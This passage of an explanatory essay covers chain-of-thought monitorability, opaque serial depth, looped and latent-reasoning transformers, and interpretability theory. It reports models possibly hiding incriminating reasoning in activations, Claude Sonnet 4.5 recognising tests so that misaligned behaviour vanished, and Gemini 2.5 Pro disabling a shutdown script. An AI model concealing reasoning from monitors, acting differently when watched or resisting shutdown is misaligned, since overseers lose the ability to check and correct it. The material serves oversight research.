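Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from a propensity to think out loud, where a model writes down reasoning that it could have done internally. A monitor can benefit from both, but a model concealing something could leave out only the reasoning that it can do internally.

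The argument also helps determine whether a model had its answer before it started to write. On a long list of swaps, the model could only have guessed the answer beforehand, so a trace that leads to the right answer must contain information the model needed. On Countdown with three numbers, the model might already have the answer before writing, because a network could try all 108 combinations in parallel. With six numbers, the same count gives about 21 million combinations, so a network would need either enormous width or a cleverer method to find the answer without a written search.

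### Experiments with a known limit

He and colleagues tested the theory on rearrangements of five objects. They used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, because otherwise a model could rule out half of the possible results by counting swaps. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a model without a trace should do no better on long lists than random guessing, which is right 1/60 of the time, or 1.7%.

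Small transformers that had learned to write the result after every rearrangement solved lists of up to 128 rearrangements without a mistake. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%. Other models, trained by reinforcement learning on lists of 32 with a reward that depended only on the answer, got 71–80% right with their traces and 1.4–1.9% without them.

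The researchers also trained models to give the running result directly at every position. Models with two layers stayed correct for about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. Doubling the layers nearly quadrupled this limit, so the models probably combined some rearrangements in parallel rather than working through a fixed number per layer.

Only models that wrote down the result of every rearrangement succeeded, while those that skipped results in their traces stayed at chance. A model with four layers can handle 30 rearrangements in one pass, so we might expect it to do well when it writes down only every second result. Trained models may therefore need much more text than the theory requires.

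The results for larger models are harder to interpret. Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters were given the same problem as a description of an object being turned. With a full trace, the largest model solved 62% of the problems with four turns and 29% of those with eight. Without a trace, no model solved more than 3%. But the models did equally badly without a trace on a version that amounts to adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 60. A circuit of fixed depth can do this for lists of any length, so serial depth cannot explain that failure. The prompt described the turns with tables, which may have hidden that addition would work.

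Four open reasoning models scored 52–82 percentage points lower on mathematics benchmarks when their traces were erased. He and colleagues say this agrees with their theorems, but nobody knows what a circuit of fixed depth could achieve on these benchmarks. The result shows that these models needed their traces, but not whether every model of the same depth would.

### How far the theorems reach

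The theorems describe what happens as a problem grows without limit. For any fixed length, a large enough network could store every answer in a table. Smaller tables also reduce the number of rounds needed. A table of all products of three rearrangements has 60³ = 216,000 entries, and a network that had memorised it could combine 81 rearrangements in four rounds (81, 27, 9, 3, 1). We therefore can't use the theorems to determine whether a particular model can solve a particular competition problem in a single forward pass.

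Many of the conclusions also depend on unproven separations between complexity classes. TC⁰ might contain all of P, though few would expect it. In that case, one forward pass would no longer have a proven disadvantage on problems in P. Transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of bits have a limit that is proven unconditionally. A single pass of such a model falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, which lacks majority gates and cannot determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It is not obvious whether real models are better described by fixed precision or by precision that grows with $\log n$, where $n$ is the context length. For a context of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 bits, and many models store their activations with 16.

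He and colleagues state that their paper's only unproved assumption is that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Their theorems do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the total time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT, not how much of a computation can run in parallel.

The theorems show that information must pass through the text, but not that people monitoring the model can read it. Like the program that adds 10 to every number it writes, a model could depend on text that people would misread. Korbak and colleagues therefore add an empirical claim, that models use words roughly as people do because they learned from human text. They also note that a trace could contain the harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

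### Measuring the depth of real models

To calculate a real network's opaque serial depth, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead of layers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the computation that does not pass through something interpretable, such as a written token. Multiplying two numbers counts as one step. Adding $n$ numbers counts as $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, because they can be added in pairs. A layer that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function has a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

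For Google's Gemma 3 models, with context length $T$, they get:

| Model | Formula | Depth at the longest context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the context of the larger model adds only 20 steps. These figures are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function. They measure elementary operations, and a single step of reasoning, such as swapping two cards, may take many of those.

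Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define more precisely which text counts as interpretable. Their rule accepts ordinary tokens if the model first learned to use them by predicting human-understandable data and developers have not since turned them into a code for something else. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, activations of width $d$ and context length $S$, they estimate

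$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of about a million tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the width adds 400, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful elementary operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

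By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly made models reason for longer by letting them write more.

Developers can calculate the measure before they train a model, but it doesn't reflect how training changes the text. If reinforcement learning makes a trace unreadable, the depth stays the same. Operations that take many steps but do little work can also inflate the measure, which is how Sheffield and colleagues explain the high figure they get for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

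### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends the activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If $p$ layers come before the loop, $k$ layers are in it and $l$ come after, then $r$ rounds give

$$\text{effective depth} = p + kr + l$$

*LoopCD* (2026) describes Huginn, a model with 2 layers before a loop, 4 inside it and 2 after it. When the loop runs 32 times, the activations pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores the weights of only 8. Raschka describes two other looped models, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which runs through its 48 layers four times.

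Looping appeals to developers because it saves memory and can make training more efficient. Raschka cites a September 2026 study which estimated that looped models needed 6.8–18% less training compute than ordinary models to predict text equally well, when both had the same number of parameters and used about the same compute per token. In another study, looping hardly changed how many facts a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics problems.

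In theory, a model with a fixed number of loops, even 32, stays within TC⁰. It can go beyond TC⁰ only if the number of loops grows with the input. In practice, the difference between 8 and 132 layers could easily decide whether a model needs to write. TC⁰ doesn't distinguish between these depths, which is one reason to measure depth as a number.

A loop can also weaken the limit if its rounds share storage. Models store some results from each layer so that attention can use them at later tokens. With shared storage, the first round for a new token may use results from the last round for the previous token. Results could then travel from late to early layers without passing through the text, and the depth could grow with every token even though the number of rounds per token stays fixed. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers tried sharing storage between rounds, but the model performed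 worse, and they released the version without sharing.

### Latent reasoning

Latent reasoning removes the written bottleneck altogether. In a design called COCONUT, the model feeds its last activations back into the first layer in place of a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how the longest unwritten path grows in several designs, with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens in total, $T_{\text{cot}}$ reasoning steps and activations of width $D$:

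| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
| --- | --- |
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent layers that pass a state from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent reasoning steps in place of text | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Memory of activations that persists between queries | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

If the model with a depth of 8,900 took 1,000 latent steps, the longest path would grow to 8.9 million.

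A model can also pass information forward through its activations while it writes out its reasoning. In the full-bandwidth transformer, proposed in August 2026, each forward pass receives both the latest token and the final activations from the previous position. In tests with a billion-parameter base model, this shortened the traces on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy, but Raschka notes that the effect disappeared after the model had learned to follow instructions. A reader could not tell from the text of such a trace how much of the reasoning passed through the activations instead.

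These designs have been hard to train so far. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes latent reasoning models as fragile and reports that training a recurrent model can take as much computation as training an ordinary one ten times its size.

### What is known about frontier models

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that GPT-6 Astra relies on a technique that makes it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was looping, also known as recurrent depth. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the computation graph of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

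That would rule out latent reasoning over thousands of steps if the figure covers a whole response rather than a single token. Pachocki did not say whether it does, and OpenAI has not published the number of loops or how the model stores results between them. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even a doubling of depth equals years of growth at the usual pace. They think OpenAI's previous models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They also think greater depth may have contributed to the drop in monitorability, but OpenAI denies this.

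Depth probably does not fully explain what Astra can do without writing. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, the theoretical limit has barely changed since 2023, yet models can now solve much harder problems without a reasoning trace. They must therefore have learned to use their depth better, and a bound on depth is little help in predicting such progress.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting looping and taking it further. Outsiders can check whether open-weight models do this. Sheffield and colleagues find that Kimi-K3, which uses recurrent layers, has much more depth per layer than standard transformers, and they consider this somewhat concerning. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on what the companies disclose. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood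 Research asks the companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with a model's architecture and training.

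## What a theory of internal strategies would need

A network's depth limits which procedures it can run without writing out intermediate steps, but many procedures fit within the same limit. Researchers have run experiments to find out which one a model uses, but most results cover a single model, task or behaviour. Hu and colleagues end their survey by calling for a unified theory that could predict how reasoning models behave. They compare it to the scaling laws of pretraining, formulas that use a language model's size, training data and computing budget to forecast how well it will predict text. No such formula forecasts which strategy a reasoning model will use on a new kind of problem.

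AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a research agenda on alignment, points out that most interpretability work is still empirical, so researchers have to extrapolate from past behaviour to future models. The sudden jump in what GPT-6 Astra could do without writing out its reasoning shows how badly such extrapolation can fail.

Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "a fake theory is worse than admitting that we don't have a theory." The same article describes a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who call the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised them to call it "G0034" and then try to convince someone that it implements some part of understanding. A researcher who names a feature "backtracking" because it responds to the word "wait" makes the same mistake as those programmers.

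### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, in *Vision* (1982), separated three questions that we can ask about any system that processes information. For the Countdown puzzle, they look like this:

| Level | Question | Possible answer for Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation | What does the system compute, and why? | An equation that uses each number once and equals the target |
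| Algorithm | Which representations and steps does it use? | Make a product near the target, then adjust it |
| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Certain attention heads, layers and written tokens |

An internal strategy is the algorithm a model uses to produce its output, while the reward in RLVR depends only on the output. When Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, it described an algorithm that gives the right sum, but its network had not used that algorithm.

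Findings about the implementation do not show which algorithm a model uses either. Lee and colleagues found attention heads that their Countdown model needs to recognise a correct solution, but a model could use such heads whether it searches forwards from the given numbers or backwards from the target. The account of the Sokoban network covers more of the three levels than any account of a reasoning model.

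### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define exactly when an algorithm describes a network. If we change an intermediate result in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network, both should produce the same new output. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied causal abstraction to neural networks in 2021.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and we suspect that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. Our hypothesized algorithm computes one intermediate variable, $S = a + b$, and then returns $S + c$. We also need a mapping from $S$ to some part $Z$ of the network's activations, such as a few neurons or a direction.

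We run the network on a base input, 1, 2 and 3, and on a source input, 4, 5 and 7. Then we run the base input again, but replace the values in $Z$ with those from the source run. This is an interchange intervention. In the algorithm, the same swap changes $S$ from 3 to 9, so the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Other outputs would point to other explanations:

| Output after the swap | What $Z$ probably holds |
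| --- | --- |
| 12 | $a + b$ |
| 13 | $b + c$ |
| 16 | The complete sum |
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |

One swap could give the expected result by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share of matches, the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b) = A_{S\leftarrow S(s)}(b)\big]$$

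Here $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm, and $P$ is the set of pairs, each made up of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

This is harder to apply to a reasoning trace. In the adding network, $Z$ can stay in one place. A Countdown model may reach 35 in its first line, its last line or never, and the number may be stored in the text, the activations or both. The mapping has to cover the variable wherever it occurs. Since the model samples its tokens, we would also have to compare the probabilities of different continuations rather than single outputs.

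Causal abstraction also gives no help in finding the algorithm. A researcher has to propose one before there is anything to test.

### Belief states

Another approach derives what a network should represent from the data it learns to predict. Its central concept is the belief state, which *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines as a summary of the text so far that is as good as the whole text for predicting what follows. If $X_{1:t}$ is the text up to position $t$, a belief state $b_t$ satisfies

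$$P(X_{t+1:T} \mid b_t) = P(X_{t+1:T} \mid X_{1:t})$$

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give a simple example. A source repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle, and an observer who starts watching at an unknown point must infer the position from the digits.

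At the start, each position has a probability of 1/3. If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the random digit must come next, since no other part of the cycle can produce this sequence. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, two positions remain possible, each with a probability of 1/2, because the 0 could be either the random digit or the start of a new cycle.

In all three situations, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is always 0 following "0, 1" and is 0 only a quarter of the time following "1, 0". A good predictor of the whole sequence should therefore distinguish these situations, even though its prediction for the next digit is the same in each.

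To update these probabilities in general, let $p_i$ be the current probability of hidden state $i$, and let $m_{ij}$ be the chance that the source moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and produces the digit just seen. The new probability of state $j$ is

$$p_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_i p_i\, m_{ik}}$$

The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

When a process has three hidden states, we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. For one process that Shai and colleagues studied, these points form a fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the process's output, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the triangle. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they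 shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method does not create the fractal.

They also studied a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). For this process, they had to combine activations from all layers to find the belief-state structure.

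These results are impressive because the researchers knew what shape to expect before they looked inside the network. The processes are tiny, though, and the networks learned only by prediction. A reward only requires a network to distinguish situations in which it should act differently. For example, if a network is rewarded for one guess at the next digit and then stops, it can treat "0, 1" and "1, 0" alike, because any guess is right half the time. Since RLVR starts from a base model that learned by prediction, the richer representation may survive, but we can't tell from the theory how much of it will.

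The numbers and target in a Countdown puzzle determine its solutions, so an ideal predictor could identify every solution from the prompt alone. A real model may become confident only after a long trace, and that confidence comes from its own computation, not from new evidence about a hidden state. A theory of reasoning needs beliefs that can change through computation without new evidence. AISI lists a related open problem, how to predict the behaviour of powerful systems that still have limited computing power.

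### Paths through activation space

Trajectory models describe how the activations move over the course of a trace. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, records the final-layer activations at every token and treats a trace as the path

$$\tau = (h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T)$$

Each point has thousands of coordinates, so the study summarises the paths with a few measures. One is the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation between points. Another is alignment, which measures how similar the traces are in their overall direction from start to finish.

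Anderson compared over 25,000 traces from two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On legal tasks, the larger model's paths took up 274 dimensions, compared with 501 for the smaller model, and their alignment rose from 0.72 to 0.94. On mathematics, both models' paths took up 501 dimensions. Anderson interprets this as a change in how the larger model reasons about law but not about mathematics. However, the measurement may have reached a ceiling, since three of the four dimension counts are 501.

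The study also tests whether the paths are regular enough to calculate the end of a trace from its beginning. Anderson trained a network to predict the endpoint from the path's first point and first step. A probe could then read the answer from the predicted endpoint in 63.6% of new legal tasks, about 10 percentage points better than simpler methods. This may mean the model had nearly settled on its answer before it reasoned, as R1 did on easy multiple-choice questions. We can learn little from a predictable endpoint about the strategy a model uses when it needs the trace.

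Another geometric finding is easy to over-interpret. Successive steps had an average cosine similarity of about −0.4 in every subject and at both sizes, so the path tends to turn back on itself. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and the other components of each layer work against each other. But random noise would give a similarity of about −0.5 without any reasoning. If every point varied independently around a common centre, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, two successive steps would share the point between them with opposite signs. Their average dot product would be $-\sigma^2 d$, and the average squared length of a step would be $2\sigma^2 d$. Final-layer activations change a lot from token to token because they determine the next word, and this alone could explain much of the result.

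Other trajectory models come closer to describing a strategy. Anderson mentions work by Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) that models the path from sentence to sentence as steady drift plus noise, with occasional switches between regimes. In a simple version,

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \mu_{z_k}(h_k) + \varepsilon_k$$

where $z_k$ is the current regime, $\mu$ the drift in that regime and $\varepsilon_k$ the noise. Such a model could predict that a trace is about to leave a regime of steady calculation, which would be useful for monitoring. To call the new regime "checking", though, we would need evidence of what the network computes there. Both of the models in Anderson's study were also ordinary chat models, so it is unclear whether their paths resemble those of a model after RLVR.

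### Several explanations for one network

Even a theory that fits all the data may not be the only one that does. The logical function XOR returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and we can build it in at least two ways:

$$A = (x \text{ OR } y) \text{ AND NOT } (x \text{ AND } y)$$

$$B = (x \text{ AND NOT } y) \text{ OR } (y \text{ AND NOT } x)$$

| $x$ | $y$ | $x$ OR $y$ | $x$ AND $y$ | $x$ AND NOT $y$ | $y$ AND NOT $x$ | Output of both |
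| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish $A$ from $B$, but an intervention can if we know where the gates are. When both inputs are 1, forcing the gate for "$x$ AND $y$" to 0 changes the output of $A$ from 0 to 1. For the same inputs, both intermediate gates in $B$ are already 0, so forcing either to 0 has no effect.

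Nobody has labelled the logic gates in a trained network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) tried the two usual ways of explaining a network on an XOR network small enough to search exhaustively. One is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself and then interpret it. The other is to start with an algorithm and search for activations that match its intermediate variables.

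Neither approach gave a unique answer. For the first, they ran every possible subcircuit as a separate network and listed all the ways to read its units as logic gates. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several readings. For the second, they counted 56 algorithms for XOR up to a certain complexity but tested only two. They found 159 mappings that passed perfectly and contained nothing superfluous, including some for each algorithm.

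Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of almost any network. A network's activations usually preserve enough information to identify the input, so a powerful mapping can use them to calculate whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can translate the new values back into activations that lead to the required output. The computation that the explanation attributes to the network then happens in the mapping.

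They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which cannot do any task. When the test was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, their mappings reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. We therefore can't treat a perfect score as evidence unless we know how much the mapping contributed to it.

### Limits on the mapping

Most researchers already restrict their mappings to linear ones, as Shai and colleagues did. They usually justify this on the grounds that networks seem to store many properties as directions in their activations. A linear map can combine activations but can't do much further computation, so a good match is more likely to reflect the network rather than the map. However, a linear map can miss anything the network stores in another form. For example, when a model predicted numbers from a bell curve in the steering experiment,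 the activations for different means did not lie on a straight line.

A more flexible rule would charge for complexity. We could prefer the explanation with the lowest total length:

$$L(\text{algorithm}) + L(\text{mapping}) + L(\text{errors})$$

If the adding network accepts only single digits, it has 1,000 possible inputs. A linear mapping from 64 activations to $S$ takes 65 numbers (one weight per activation and an offset), whereas an unrestricted mapping could be a table with 1,000 entries. We have learned something about the network if 65 numbers predict the effects of swaps on all the inputs, but a mapping that needs the whole table just contains the answers. However, the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy once we allow nonlinear mappings.

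Tests on new inputs avoid some of this problem. We can fit the mapping on digits up to 6 and test it on 7, 8 and 9, for which a table would have no entries. The results with random weights also suggest fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained network as a control. If the mapping does just as well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned.

These restrictions can narrow the choice of explanations but still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable, and that an explanation may only need to predict behaviour and let people change it. This seems right for many purposes, because two explanations that agree on every input and intervention of interest are interchangeable. But we usually want an explanation of a reasoning model to predict its behaviour in untested cases, where two explanations that agree on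 every test so far may disagree.

### What the theory would have to supply

A theory of strategies would first need a unit. Sentences are convenient, but Gandhi and colleagues' model stopped writing its checks and must still have made them. A better candidate is a state together with rules for using it:

$$o_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_k), \qquad z_{k+1} = u(z_k, o_k)$$

Here the state $z_k$ is what the model has worked out so far, wherever it stores this. π gives the probability of each next operation $o_k$, and $u$ updates the state. In Countdown, the state might contain the results of the last two attempts, and π might contain the rule suggested earlier for when to go back. The state should contain only what helps predict the next operations, much as a belief state does for text. Researchers have used probes and autoencoders to find candidate operations, but π is still largely unknown.

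We would also need a test for whether two models use the same strategy. Since identical traces are not enough and requiring identical wiring would be too strict, we could compare how the models respond to interventions. Suppose both models solve the puzzle for 38 with 5 × 7 + 3, and we change the activations that represent the target so that they represent 41 instead. A model that works forwards will still make 35, add 3 and then reject the result. A model that works backwards will subtract 3 from 41 and look for a way to make 38 from 5 and 7. Two models that respond alike to many such changes share a strategy in a useful sense, even if they try the failed combinations in different orders.

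The theory has to cover text and activations together, since a strategy can use both. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes one way to collect the necessary data. An agent moves around a grid with a key and a door. Probes use its activations to predict its location, whether it has the key, and the status of the door, first at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the reasoning, just before the agent acts. Each time, they use 2,880 activations from each of three tokens. The researchers combine the three predictions into one distribution over the possible states and measure its uncertainty, which would be 2 bits if four states were equally likely.

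Comparing the two readings could show whether the model's beliefs changed while it wrote, and comparing the second reading with the action could show whether the model acted on those beliefs. The probes are trained on 80% of the possible states and tested only on new ones, so they cannot succeed by memorising. But if the model writes "I have the key" in its trace, a probe may detect that sentence rather than a belief. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the sentence and the activations separately.

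The strictest requirement is that a theory make correct predictions about cases other than those that suggested it. In Sokoban, the mechanism explained why the network failed on larger boards and how to repair it. A theory of a reasoning model should likewise predict where a strategy will fail, for instance after how many steps or on which kind of problem. Hu and colleagues add that many findings hold only for one architecture or training run, and suggest benchmarks that measure whether an explanation also holds for other models.

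Finally, the theory should connect strategies with training. Given a set of strategies, their starting shares and their success rates, the selection formula predicts how the mix will shift, but not which new strategies will appear. Hu and colleagues review studies that divide reinforcement learning into two stages. Traces first get shorter while the model quickly acquires basic skills, then longer while it slowly learns to link them through planning. On this account, "aha" moments appear when the model masters the words that introduce a new plan. Researchers currently recognise the stages after the fact. If this account is right, a theory should use the base model's skills and the difficulty of the problems to predict when the second stage will begin.

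### Useful tools without a full theory

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was among those that tried hardest to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up this aim. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

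Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test.

Nanda and colleagues also draw on their work with sparse autoencoders, which occupied them for much of 2024. They measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders rebuilt activations, but say this taught them little about whether the method works. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false. They still value autoencoders for finding things nobody was looking for.

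Sometimes the simplest method is enough, which is to read the model's reasoning traces and test the explanation they suggest by changing the prompt. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a set of mathematics problems, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like resistance to human control, but the traces suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

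Anthropic moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's team used to focus on a full account of how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Another reason is that models have caused incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of detail.

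The strongest argument for this approach is that if developers deploy powerful models within a few years, a partial tool that works now may prevent more harm than a theory that arrives later. Some systems are already useful even though nobody understands them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the structure of proteins, works even though it relies on statistical associations that people cannot interpret. But she also said that to trust a system, including in fields where they cannot verify its results, people need it to get the right answers for the right reasons.

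Critics think that measuring everything by tasks will discourage work aimed at understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods which look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, yet have to compete with them on the same scores. The methods that score well then survive, even if they explain nothing. One reader of the DeepMind post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements.

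Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and say that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. They cannot rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time. But they argue that too many researchers already prefer such work, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. They also accept tasks that test understanding itself, such as deriving a prediction from a hypothesis about a model and checking it. The intervention that changes the Countdown target from 38 to 41 would be such a test, so part of the work towards a theory could meet their standard.

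The practical approach still needs theory to interpret the steering result for Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting the vector revealed behaviour that the ordinary test had missed, but the 8% figure is a good estimate for real use only if subtracting it removes the model's recognition of tests and little else. To check that, researchers need at least a partial account of how recognising a test affects the model's choice of action.

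AISI's *Interpretability* warns that current tools may not work on future models because of their cost, their known flaws and the possibility that such models will use concepts foreign to people. It suggests trying the tools on systems that already exceed human ability, such as chess programs. Models that reason in activations instead of text would be especially hard to interpret, since researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the words that activate it.
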